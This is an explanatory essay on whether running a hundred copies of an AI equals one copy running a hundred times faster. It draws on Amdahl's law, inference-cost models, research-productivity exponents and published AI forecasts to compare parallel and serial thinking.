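# Does copying a mind a hundred times multiply its intellectual output a hundredfold?

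## Compute, copies, speed and output

Anyone who can run one copy of an AI model can run more copies by adding hardware, and can run each copy faster with better hardware. How much more intellectual work this produces is a question in the economics and forecasting of artificial intelligence, and it also applies to any other mind that might one day run on a computer. A copy here means one running instance of a model or digital mind, and all copies start from the same learned state.

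A simple argument is based on the amount of calculation that thinking takes. A human brain performs a certain amount of calculation per second (estimates vary widely), so one hundred people perform one hundred times as much. An AI that thinks the way a person does, but one hundred times faster, also performs one hundred times as much. By this argument, the fast AI is worth about one hundred people, and so are one hundred copies that each think at human speed.

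Compute, meaning the amount of calculation or the hardware capacity to do it, is equal in all these cases. Forecasters often equate cases this way. *How much is 1.8 million years of work*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the language models of 2030, assumes that such systems learn at a rate proportional both to how fast each one works and to how many run at once. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* adds up the calculation done by all eight billion human brains and recommends comparing that total with the total for all AIs. The total thinking done, or cognitive labour, is correctly found by multiplying the number of minds by their speed and by the hours they work, but this does not show whether equal amounts of thinking lead to equal results.

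### Three ways to spend one hundred times the compute

Suppose a laboratory that runs one copy of a model receives one hundred times as much hardware. It can run one hundred copies at the old speed, try to run a single copy one hundred times faster, or train and run a larger model that needs one hundred times the calculation for each step of thought, in the hope of better thoughts. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls the extremes of these options collective, speed and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on the book, compares them to a baker baking more cakes, baking a cake faster, or baking better cakes.

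Suppose a baker takes an hour to make a cake. One hundred such bakers in one hundred kitchens make one hundred cakes an hour. So does a single baker whose hands and oven all run one hundred times faster, finishing a cake every 36 seconds. The two bakeries have the same daily output, but a customer who wants one cake waits an hour at the first and 36 seconds at the second. Neither bakery can make a cake that only a master baker can make.

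Latency is the wait for one result, and throughput is the number of results per unit of time. Hiring ninety-nine more bakers raised throughput but did not reduce latency, because the steps in making a cake are serial. A baker has to mix the batter before baking it, and bake the cake before icing it. The length of the longest chain of dependent steps is the job's serial depth. Separate cakes do not depend on one another, so the bakers can make them in parallel.

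### What speed costs a language model

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the model must produce them one after another. The calculation that yields the next token is called a forward pass. In *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt explains that if a thousand passes run side by side and each takes a second, the time for a forward pass is one second, not a millisecond. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives an example on Nvidia chips that are now a few generations old. A typical large model needed about 200 matrix multiplications in sequence for each token, at roughly 100 microseconds each. That makes 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second for any one reader, though the chips could serve many other readers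 in the same 20 milliseconds.

Could the laboratory simply put its extra chips to work on the one answer? Up to a point. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, built a mathematical model of this for the research institute Epoch. To produce a token, the hardware must read the whole model out of memory. Splitting the model over n chips cuts the reading time to a fraction 1/n. But the chips must exchange partial results after every multiplication, and the exchange takes longer the more chips take part. In the simplest version:

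time per token = a(√n − 1) + b/n

Here b is the time one chip would need to read the entire model, and a is a communication delay that grows with the number of layers in the model. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, running on Nvidia's H100 chips, b is about 42 milliseconds and a is about 0.64 milliseconds. A single chip would produce about 24 tokens a second if the model fitted into its memory, which it does not. The optimum is 26 chips, which produce 234 tokens a second. With 100 chips, the formula gives only about 160 tokens a second, because adding chips past the optimum slows the answer. Erdil's fuller calculation, which uses more realistic delays, puts the optimum for a compressed version of Llama 3 70B at 24 chips.

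On this hardware, using one hundred times the chips speeds up one copy tenfold at best, so the laboratory would do better to run more copies on the remaining chips. The company Groq makes chips with about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, and Erdil reports that they served models two to three times faster than the fastest Nvidia-based provider. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass, can halve the time per token by turning some serial work into parallel work.

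The larger model is slower. Erdil's rule of thumb is that a model's speed falls with the square root of its number of parameters, so a model one hundred times larger writes about ten times more slowly. Google's PaLM models fit this well, with best times per token of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The rule is for models that use all their parameters on every token, and Erdil cautions that the fit is partly due to neglected factors cancelling out. Developers can also improve quality without training a bigger model. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* describes techniques that apply more compute when the model answers, which a company might use to get a more capable system for itself or a few customers, though it could then run fewer copies. *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster*, a newsletter column from DeepLearning.AI, presents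 teams of agents as another way to improve performance. An agent is a copy that works on a task over many steps and can use tools.

Some companies now charge extra for speed. Anthropic sells its model Claude Opus 5.5 at two speeds. According to *Fast mode*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the fast setting runs the same model, with the same intelligence, at up to 2.5 times the output speed. Anthropic charges 20 dollars per million output tokens at the standard speed and 40 at the fast one. At full speed, an hour of a fast copy's writing therefore costs five times as much as an hour of a standard copy's. The same money would run five standard copies, which together would write twice as much as the fast one. The difference was larger when Anthropic first offered a fast mode, for an earlier model. Willison (2026) noted that the same 2.5-fold speed then cost six times the normal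 price per token, so one fast copy cost as much to run as fifteen standard ones. Prices are commercial decisions and only a rough guide to what the hardware can do, but customers who pay for the fast mode give up a good deal of throughput for a shorter wait.

Buyers seem willing to make that trade. Erdil's cost curves matched the speeds at which companies sold access to open models only when he assumed that a token's value to the customer rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so that a token delivered twice as fast is worth about eight times as much. Many of those customers were presumably people waiting at a screen, so the figure may have little bearing on research.

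### Amdahl's law

The job itself also limits how much extra hardware can speed it up, a problem computer designers met long before language models. In 1967 many of them expected the next large advances to come from connecting many computers together, but Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued for the single fast processor. About 40% of the instructions in typical programs went on what he called data management housekeeping, which seemed to be sequential. A dedicated effort might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, so parallel processors could raise total throughput to at most five to seven times the sequential rate. He also noted that two processors with a shared memory took about 2.2 times the hardware of one and gave 1.8 times the performance. Judging by past machines, twice the hardware in a single larger machine should give four times the performance.

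Amdahl's paper contained no equations. The formula that now carries his name is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

N is the number of workers, p is the share of the work that they can divide among themselves, and 1 − p is the share that has to happen in sequence. Suppose a wedding cake takes one baker 60 hours, with 57 spent making sugar flowers and three spent assembling the cake. Any number of bakers can make flowers at the same time, but only one can assemble the cake, so p is 0.95. One hundred bakers would finish the flowers in 34 minutes, and assembly would still take three hours. The whole job would take a little over three and a half hours, a speed-up of about 17. Even with a million bakers, the speed-up would stay below 20, because the assembly time would not change.

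| Share the workers can divide (p) | Speed-up with 100 workers | Ceiling with unlimited workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 1,000 |

Even when 99% of a job divides perfectly, the hundred workers score only about 50. One worker at one hundred times the speed would score 100 in every row, because they would do the assembly faster as well as the flowers, as long as nothing in the job has to wait for a slower outside world. The figures for the hundred workers are also a best case, because the formula includes no time for splitting up the job, talking, or doing the same flower twice.

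Twenty-one years later, Gustafson (1988) reported results in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* that seemed to refute Amdahl's formula. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial share of the work was between 0.4% and 0.8%, so the formula allows speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. They got speed-ups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016.

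Amdahl's formula holds for a problem of fixed size, but Gustafson pointed out that people with a bigger machine seldom run the old problem sooner. They run a finer simulation in the same time, and mostly the parallel part of the work grows. If the running time is fixed and the problem expands, the speed-up is N + (1 − N)s′, where N is the number of workers and s′ is the share of its time that the parallel machine spends on serial work. With one hundred workers and s′ at 5%, the speed-up is 95, compared with 17 from Amdahl's formula with a 5% serial share. This gain helps someone who wants a larger or more detailed result, but not someone who wants the original result sooner.

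### Three kinds of output

Which of these figures applies depends on what one counts as output, and people who disagree about copies are often counting different things.

Output can be measured by the number of independent tasks finished. If one hundred copies each answer a different, unrelated question, they produce one hundred times as many answers as one copy in the same time. The same goes for summarising contracts or translating manuals. No single answer arrives sooner, but that hardly matters for a large pile of separate work, and at the prices above copies are the cheaper way to get through it. The simple argument is right for this kind of output, so the dispute is about the other two kinds.

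Another measure is how soon a single hard problem gets solved. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding one fact on the internet. A person running at ten times the speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one, depending on how much their individual times vary and whether they find a clever way to complement each other. Problems differ enormously in how well they can be divided. Trying every combination of a lock can be split almost perfectly among any number of people, but a proof in which each lemma rests on the one before can hardly be split at all, at least until someone has found the lemmas. Some problems may need an idea that no copy of a given model would have, however many copies there are and however long they think.

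The last measure of output is a whole field's rate of progress, such as the number of useful advances a year in battery chemistry. A large workforce can divide up a field's many open problems, but later results build on earlier ones, and two groups can spend a year on the same discovery. Economists summarize the net effect with the parallel exponent λ, where N times as many researchers produce N to the power λ times the rate of progress. One hundred times the researchers would produce one hundred times the progress if λ were 1, but only ten times if it were 0.5. The exponent describes the effect of adding researchers, so it is not enough to predict what would happen if the existing researchers thought one hundred times faster.

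## The case that a hundredfold speed equals a hundred people

The claim that a hundredfold speed equals a hundred people has four premises. First, thinking is calculation, so a chip that performs the right calculations can think as well as a brain. Second, people have roughly equal compute in their heads, so a person can serve as a unit. Third, anyone with spare hardware can use it for faster thought or for more copies. Fourth, output depends only on total cognitive labour, however many minds do it. If all four are true, the equivalence holds for any kind of work.

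The argument is strongest when it compares a mind with itself, as when the same digital mind, with the same software, runs either as a hundred copies at human speed or as one copy at a hundred times human speed. Comparing different kinds of mind by their compute is much riskier, because equal computation gives equal thinking only if the software is also equal. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, attributes most of the difference between the two species to better algorithms. He reasons that if making an early hominid's brain four times larger had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner, because it can change the size of an organ quickly.

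A mind that runs a hundred times faster than a person can replace a hundred people because it can do each person's work in turn. Suppose an archive holds one hundred boxes of letters, and a historian needs a week to read a box. One hundred historians finish in a week. A historian who reads and thinks one hundred times faster spends a hundredth of a week on each box, and also finishes in a week. If the hundred people have different training, the fast mind can acquire it. A four-year degree would take it about two weeks, provided someone could supply the books and lectures at that rate. One hundred degrees would take it four years, the same time a hundred students need when they study side by side.

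A mind running a hundred times faster can do whatever a hundred people can do in the same time, as long as it can store everything they would have known. The hundred people can replace the fast mind only if the work can be divided among them, as boxes of letters can, and for finished tasks of that kind the two are equivalent. But people mostly use this equivalence to forecast the rate of progress in AI research, where it is much less obvious that the work can be divided.

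### From emulated brains to 10,000 engineers

The argument developed alongside a dispute about how suddenly AI might overtake the rest of the economy. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects several years of that dispute, including the transcript of a public debate in 2011. There the economist Robin Hanson discussed whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a brain and run a model of it on a computer. He said that if computing were already cheap when the first emulation worked, its makers could produce a large number of them very quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI theory, added that the first emulation might run at a thousandth of human speed or a thousand times human speed, depending on the price of computing power then. Cheap hardware could therefore lead to either a large population of emulations or a very fast individual.

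Yudkowsky hoped to build an AI so unlike a brain that nobody could say how fast it ran relative to a person. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* noted that computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do, but a language model producing 50 tokens a second writes only about twenty times faster than a quick typist. "One hundred times faster" therefore has a clear meaning for an emulated brain, but its meaning for a language model depends on the task.

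The 2012 forum essay *Why AI may not foom* treats faster hardware and more hardware as equivalent. An AI should find improvements to its own software twice as fast if its hardware is twice as fast, or if it has twice as much hardware and can divide the search perfectly, which the essay calls a reasonable approximation. In this model, intelligence is software quality multiplied by hardware, so an AI with four times the hardware is four times as smart.

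The essay used the equivalence to argue that progress might be slow. An AI that matched all the world's AI researchers combined would make progress at the same rate they do. If it arrived in 2080, after eighty years of research, its first year of work would add one year's progress to the previous eighty, and doubling the quality of its software would take more than half a century. The essay does not defend the assumption that the work divides perfectly. It later notes that a programmer who spends 5% of the working day looking through code gains only about 5% from a tool that does this instantly. This is Amdahl's reasoning, but the essay does not apply it to the extra hardware.

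In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Brian Tomasik wrote that if a human-level AI could think 10,000 times faster than a human, then "assuming linear scaling, it would be worth ..." He expected the world to have far more than 10,000 AI developers by then, but with enough hardware, the AI could copy itself until its total thinking far exceeded theirs.

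Elsewhere in the same essay, Tomasik doubts the assumption. Human projects show diminishing returns as they add workers. Computers may divide work better because they are more uniform and communicate faster, but he expects some overhead to remain, and some tasks may not divide at all.

Neither these doubts about large groups nor Amdahl's limit applies to a single fast mind. If a group's output grows more slowly than its size, Tomasik's AI is worth at least 10,000 engineers, as long as nothing else slows it down.

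Tomasik also guessed that AI research could go at least ten times faster with ten to fifty times the funding. If funding stands in for researchers and the speed-up is exactly ten, the parallel exponent λ is between about 0.6 and 1. At 0.6, one hundred times the researchers would produce about 16 times the progress. Someone who uses the equivalence can therefore still expect copies to scale far less than linearly.

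A recent version of this argument appears in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a self-described speculative post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The scenario is an AI company at the point when AI can do all of its research. The company can run 20,000 copies at once, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher and fifty times as fast. The post multiplies the number of copies by their speed to get a million researchers, who can also merge in groups of fifty into one person thinking fifty times faster. The post's estimate after a year of further progress is 20 million copies at 200 times human speed. The same multiplication gives four billion workers, each well beyond the best human.

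Only part of that fiftyfold advantage is speed. The post assumes a factor of 5 for faster thought, 3 for working all hours without getting tired, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for varying the compute used on each step or switching to a cheaper and faster model. The product is 60, rounded down to 50. Multiplying the number of minds by the speed and hours factors alone gives 300,000 researchers. The rest of the million depends on guesses about how well the copies would work together and manage their compute.

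### How many people is a machine worth?

A mind running a hundred times faster is equivalent to a hundred people whether a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second or a thousand times as many. The number of operations matters only for estimating how many people a particular machine is equivalent to.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* uses an estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for one person, about what a single H100 chip performs. In *A Person of Compute* (2023), the programmer George Hotz set the figure twenty times higher, at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Reaching that speed took a full rack of 64 Nvidia A100 chips, an older model, and about 30 kilowatts of power.

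| Machine | People, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each | People, at 2 × 10¹⁶ each |
|---|---|---|
| The 2,048 A100 chips that trained Meta's LLaMA | 639 | 32 |
| A Google computer with 9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second | 9,000 | 450 |
| A machine costing 100 billion dollars at 2023 prices | 8 million | 400,000 |

Hotz included the last machine because he believed the International Space Station had cost the same amount, 100 billion dollars. He called the machine's computing power, equivalent to 400,000 people, "one Tampa of compute", after the city in Florida. With the smaller estimate of the brain, the same money buys twenty Tampas. Hotz expected hardware performance to double every two years. At that pace, the twentyfold difference brings forward the date at which a given machine matches humanity by almost nine years.

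Person-years are even less reliable. Training the largest LLaMA model occupied the cluster for about 500 hours, which Hotz counts as 32 people for three weeks, or about two person-years. That count assumes people work around the clock. With a working year of 2,000 hours, the same run took eight person-years, or 160 with the smaller estimate of the brain's compute. None of these figures means that people could have trained the model in that much working time, because they cannot apply their brains' compute to whatever calculation they choose.

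### Counting copies directly

Forecasters can count copies instead of making comparisons with the brain. Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so a company that has just trained one has the hardware to run a very large number of copies. Dividing the training compute by the compute one copy needs for a year gives the number of copy-years the company could run with the same compute.

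In the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky supposed that the first AI able to do more or less any intellectual task a human can would arrive around 2036. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculated that the compute used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Two years later, in the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the copies to outnumber the few hundred researchers and engineers at a leading AI laboratory by more than 100,000 to one. They would work day and night, and later at ten or more times human speed.

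*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the compute needed to train a leading model of the time could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. The number would reach many millions within a few years if developers used efficiency gains to run more copies rather than faster ones. Forethought expects that by the time AI can do all AI research, the copies will equal millions of top human researchers, assuming that each copy matches one.

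Forethought says that if that assumption fails, the first systems able to replace human experts might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. Forethought expects the thinking time to fall soon after such systems appear. Until it does, counting each copy as one expert would overstate the workforce several thousandfold, a much larger difference than the disagreement about the brain makes.

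Comparing the compute involved makes the gap less surprising. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that one forward pass of a leading language model of the time took between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations. A copy writing 50 tokens a second therefore uses between 1/200 and 1/20 of the smaller estimate of a brain's compute. One hundred thousand such copies have the compute of 500 to 5,000 people, or only 25 to 250 if Hotz is right. Someone who counts each copy as a person is no longer measuring people by compute, and needs separate evidence that a copy can do a person's job.

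The largest numbers come from projecting growth. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates the growth of effective compute, which is hardware adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Each year, chips give about 1.5 times as much calculation per dollar, spending on them grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the calculation needed to a third. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25, which the report rounds down to ten. After ten years at that rate, the world could run ten billion copies for each one it can run today, more than one for every living person. The twentyfold disagreement about the brain would then shift a forecast by only about 16 months.

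Much of that growth depends on people spending more every year. If spending stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed job would fall at least fourfold a year, so the money that runs one copy today would run about a thousand after five years and a million after ten. The newsletter ninzaverse projects a hundred million copies after five years, assuming that the same money buys ten times more AI each year. That rate is well above the fourfold estimate, and even it would produce only 100,000 copies. The DeepMind report also warns that more advanced AI may need much larger models, which would use up part of the gain.

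In the same report, Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a system that can outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and can do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. If output were proportional to cognitive labour, a few hundred thousand human-level copies could match those experts within a year, and getting from human-level AI to superintelligence would only require buying more hardware. The report treats large collectives of AI systems as one possible route, but it lists three others and discusses what might slow each of them down, so it does not rely on the equivalence.

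### What copies have that new employees lack

A copy that thinks exactly as well and as fast as a person would still be more convenient to employ. A laboratory that wants one hundred more chemists has to find people with about twenty years of education each, recruit them, and teach them how the laboratory works. It can start one hundred copies of an AI chemist as soon as it has the hardware. Genewein and colleagues point out that operators can copy an AI's memory as well as its code. A copy of an agent that has spent six months on a project therefore starts with six months' experience of it. Developers could train one specialist, run thousands of copies while there is work, then halt them without losing the skill.

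Copies also work longer hours. A week has 168 hours, 4.2 times a standard working week, so Redwood Research's factor of 3 for this is modest. Tomasik adds that digital minds would concentrate on their assigned tasks, but he notes that such advantages are in calendar time. The copies do more thinking each week, but an hour of their thinking isn't necessarily worth more than an hour of a person's.

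People pass on what they know by talking and writing, which is slow and loses a great deal. Identical copies could share complete records of what each has seen and done. They could also average the changes that learning makes to their internal settings, so that each copy learns from the others' experience. Genewein and colleagues caution that watching someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make good ones. Even so, one hundred copies that shared what they learned could outperform one hundred new employees of equal ability.

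A single fast mind doesn't need this sharing. By the end of the week, the fast historian has read all one hundred boxes and may notice that a name in the third reappears in the ninetieth. If a hundred historians each read one box, someone has to compare their notes to find that connection. Copies could do this faster than people, but they would still have to do it.

### Which premises the rival views deny

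Some people think speed is worth more than copies, because extra copies cannot shorten a chain of steps that each depend on the one before. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* lists this contrast between faster thought and more thought among the questions to settle, along with how well groups of people scale.

People who think research can use only so many copies reject the premise that output follows total cognitive labour. They can accept every headcount in this section and still expect little from the last million copies, which might repeat ideas others have already had or wait for the same experiments.

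Those who think the quality of minds matters more than their speed or number object to measuring intellectual output in people, since a hundred ordinary researchers may never have an idea that one exceptional researcher would have. Yudkowsky takes this side in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he expects better algorithms to matter more than speed. He writes that sped-up humans would not be superintelligences, and that the dominant species on the planet is not the one with the fastest neurons.

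## The case that speed is worth more than copies

Suppose the letters in the historian's archive are in a language that takes two years to learn. One hundred historians who start learning it together will read their first letter after two years. A historian who thinks and studies one hundred times faster will read it after about a week, as long as the lessons keep pace. Extra historians don't shorten the wait because the second year's lessons build on the first year's, so they can't divide the lessons among themselves. A commenter on *How much is 1.8 million years of work* suggested that, past some point, learning in general may depend on serial thinking time, in which case more copies add nothing.

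Some people conclude from cases like this that a mind one hundred times faster is worth more than a hundred people. The two are still equal at finishing unrelated tasks. Speed has the advantage in solving a single hard problem, and probably in a field's rate of progress, though people disagree about how large that advantage is.

### Time as a resource

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* argues that what separates the early twenty-first century from the eleventh is mostly time. Yudkowsky treats time as an economic resource, which he defines as "the ability for events to happen one after another." Engineers could not invent the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, and nobody could invent the transistor until someone had discovered electricity.

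Computers can carry out very long sequences of steps in a short time. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, the longest possible conversation would contain about 10¹² remarks. Yudkowsky estimates that a 2013 processor could carry out about 10¹⁴ sequential steps in a day. A processor's step is far simpler than a remark, so we can't infer from this how many thoughts would fit into a day. But it explains why he expected some kind of very fast thinking to arrive eventually.

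But the population also grew enormously over the thousand years, which increased the total amount of thinking. The comparison can't separate the effect of that increase from the effect of a longer sequence of events.

The necessary chain of steps may also have been shorter than the elapsed time suggests. Suppose a maze has a direct route that takes twenty minutes to walk, but so many dead ends that one person usually needs a day to get out. One hundred people trying different turns might find the exit in little more than twenty minutes. That would save nearly all of the day, though adding more people could never bring the time below twenty minutes. Much of the time between the eleventh century and the twenty-first also went on dead ends, or passed without anyone working on the next step.

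Yudkowsky guesses that the thinking that separated his views in 2013 from those he held sixteen years earlier would amount to about twenty days of sequential thought, or maybe much less. Nobody knows whether the same ratio holds for the whole millennium, but if it did, the necessary chain of thought would take three or four years. His argument shows that adding people cannot reduce the time below some minimum, but that minimum could be a small fraction of the time it actually took.

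He finds a firmer limit in the brain. Human neurons can fire only about one hundred times a second, so whatever a person does in one second can involve at most about one hundred steps in sequence, a limit neuroscientists call the hundred-step rule. Billions of neurons may together perform billions of calculations to recognise a face, but they cannot perform a billion in sequence. A factory could not run a process with a million successive steps either, because it would take too long and cost too much.

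The hundred-step rule also shows that a system can do a lot with few serial steps. A brain recognises a face within those hundred steps because so many neurons work at once. Yudkowsky himself credits the brain's parallel pattern recognition for how well the chess champion Garry Kasparov played against IBM's computer Deep Blue while considering about two moves a second. One hundred copies may not be able to do the same, because neurons are much more closely connected than separate people or copies.

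### Why Intel did not hire twice as many researchers

Yudkowsky also looks for serial depth in industry. Intel was spending about 17% of its sales on research and development, so doubling its research staff would have been difficult but possible. Yet it had not doubled its staff to try to bring out new generations of chips twice as fast. He infers that Intel expected its largest returns from discoveries that could only come after the current ones. If every valuable discovery had been reachable from what Intel already knew, twice as many researchers could have made them all in half the time.

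Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel may have had good reason to wait because it expected to build on discoveries from outside the company. Yudkowsky includes this alternative explanation in a footnote.

Researchers waiting for someone else's results would wait just as long if they thought twice as fast. If Shulman is right, Intel's decision is not evidence that faster researchers would have been worth more than additional ones.

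Money could also explain the decision. Doubling the staff would have cost roughly another 17% of sales, and Intel may have doubted that faster chip generations would earn that much extra, even if the work divided perfectly. It may also have been unable to find enough good people. The decision shows only that Intel did not expect more researchers to be worth their cost.

Yudkowsky makes a broader version of this argument. He thinks an extra decade is worth much more to science as a whole than extra scientists. The world had vastly more scientists between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, but in his judgement it did not change more in the later period. He admits that he is judging most fields from a great distance.

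One of his possible explanations for the poor returns from hiring more scientists is that science is inherently serial. He finds it more plausible that the cause is how people organise science, and he does not expect the same problems in a single AI that expands onto more hardware. If he is right, those poor returns are weak evidence about what more copies of an AI would achieve.

### Bostrom's fast minds and large groups

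Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes speed superintelligence from collective superintelligence without relying on any particular reading of history. According to extracts from the book on the web page *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. His example is an emulated brain on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

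A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing thinking system across many general fields. Bostrom thinks this form works best on problems that break easily into parts, which the members can solve in parallel and check independently. People guessing a password, for example, can divide up the possibilities, and each can test a guess without consulting the others. But if people each write one part of a scientific theory, nobody may be able to tell whether any part is right until someone has put them all together.

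A group can improve by adding members or by organising them better, but it doesn't react faster than its members do. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can try to stop the thief about as quickly as anyone else could. The company as a whole can contribute only what it worked out beforehand, such as its procedures and the decision to have an employee there, which may have taken months or years.

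A group also has to divide its work and usually has more communication overhead, so *Superintelligence 5* concludes that a comparable fast mind can do anything a group can do, at least as well. Bostrom adds that either kind of superintelligence could eventually create the other, and so do everything the other can. For example, a very fast engineer could build hardware for a million copies, and a million copies could design faster chips.

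### A 900-fold rise in thinking

How much more speed is worth than copies depends on how quickly the returns to extra copies diminish. We can quantify this with a scenario from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a set of interviews with AI researchers. An AI company replaces each employee with 30 copies that have the same skills and think 30 times faster, which increases the company's cognitive labour 900-fold.

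Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use the same scenario and treat its two factors of 30 differently. They apply the parallel exponent λ to the number of copies but not to their speed. Leaving experiments aside for the moment, this gives:

progress multiplier = speed × (number of copies)^λ

Speed and number are both measured relative to the original workforce. At λ = 0.4, 30 times as many researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 30^0.4, or about 3.9. Making each of them 30 times faster multiplies it by another 30, for a total of about 117. The company could also get its 900-fold rise entirely from copies or entirely from speed.

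| Source of the 900-fold rise | Progress at λ = 0.4 | Progress at λ = 0.6 | Progress at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 times as many researchers, at the old speed | 15 times | 59 times | 900 times |
| 30 times as many, each 30 times faster | 117 times | 231 times | 900 times |
| The same number, each 900 times faster | 900 times | 900 times | 900 times |

The simple equivalence holds only in the last column. At λ = 0.4, making every researcher in a field one hundred times faster would increase progress as much as multiplying their number by 100,000. At λ = 0.6, the equivalent multiple is about 2,200.

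These figures assume that λ stays constant as the workforce grows, which is doubtful over such a wide range. If λ were always 0.4, a thousand researchers would make only 16 times as much progress as one. That is hard to believe of a field with a thousand separate problems, although 0.4 could still be realistic for adding people to a field that is already large.

The bottom row also depends on the assumption that everything the researchers wait for speeds up as much as they do, including their experiments, their computing jobs and replies from outsiders. If waiting took up a tenth of the original working time and the waits didn't get shorter, researchers who thought 900 times faster would progress less than ten times as fast as before.

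Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably several times over. Engineers who thought one hundred times faster would have nearly 17 hours of thinking in those ten minutes, but testing the machinery would take just as long. A fast mind could plan many tests in turn and then run them at the same time, so it would still do no worse than a group of copies, but it would lose most of its advantage over them.

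Davidson and Houlden allow for this by treating computing power for experiments as a second input to research and holding it constant. Under their middle estimates, λ is 0.6 and progress grows only with the square root of effective labour. The thirtyfold rise in numbers then multiplies progress by 2.8 and the thirtyfold rise in speed multiplies it by 5.5, for a combined increase of about 15 times. A 900-fold rise from copies alone would multiply progress by about 8, compared with 30 from speed alone. Speed still adds more than copies, but its advantage is much smaller than in the table.

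The researchers in the interviews were cautious too. There were only five, all current or former employees of leading AI companies, and they thought AI progress might be 2 to 20 times faster in this scenario. Most said the main limit was the time experiments take to run.

### Slowing the researchers down

Because it is hard to imagine what thousands of very fast researchers would achieve, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland suggest imagining slow ones first, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. Their NormalCorp is a future AI company with 4,000 researchers and engineers, who have a year to improve its algorithms. SlowCorp has the same total amount of computing, but only one week and 800 people, none of them better than the median at a leading company. They guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's achievements.

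AutomatedCorp has 200,000 researchers who are as good as the best in the world and think 50 times as fast. The post argues that if a 50-fold loss of speed hurts SlowCorp so much, a 50-fold gain should help AutomatedCorp a great deal. Its best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. The comparison gives much less weight to the extra staff than to the extra speed. It roughly assumes a λ of 0.3 for the increase from 4,000 people to 200,000, so 50 times the staff counts as only about three times the labour.

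The comparison is a useful challenge to the view that faster researchers would make little difference. But the three companies differ in speed, numbers and talent, so each of these may contribute to a strong intuition that SlowCorp would do badly. Part of the handicap could also come from having only a week, since people need time to start a project and to switch between tasks. To compensate for this, the post suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks.

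### One line of thought

A fast mind has one line of thought and one set of blind spots, and it lacks the variety of training and habits found among one hundred people. Trammell suggests that a team of one hundred Einsteins might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than Einstein paired with the physicist Niels Bohr. One Einstein thinking a hundred times faster might also have made slower progress than the pair.

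The same worry applies to Yudkowsky's thousand years. He quotes the physicist Max Planck's claim that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up used to it. To the extent that Planck was right, the thousand years also helped by bringing in people who had not yet made up their minds. A single mind that thought for a thousand subjective years would have no newcomers.

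*Superintelligence 5* answers the objection about variety by arguing that a single fast system could use different approaches at different times. A person would find this difficult, because nobody can decide to forget a conviction. A digital mind could do it more easily if its operators saved a copy of its starting state. They could run that state one hundred times in succession, with a different approach each time. They could also let one hundred copies take turns on the same fast machine, each getting a hundredth of every second. From outside, each copy would seem to work at ordinary speed, and it would be as independent as if it had its own computer.

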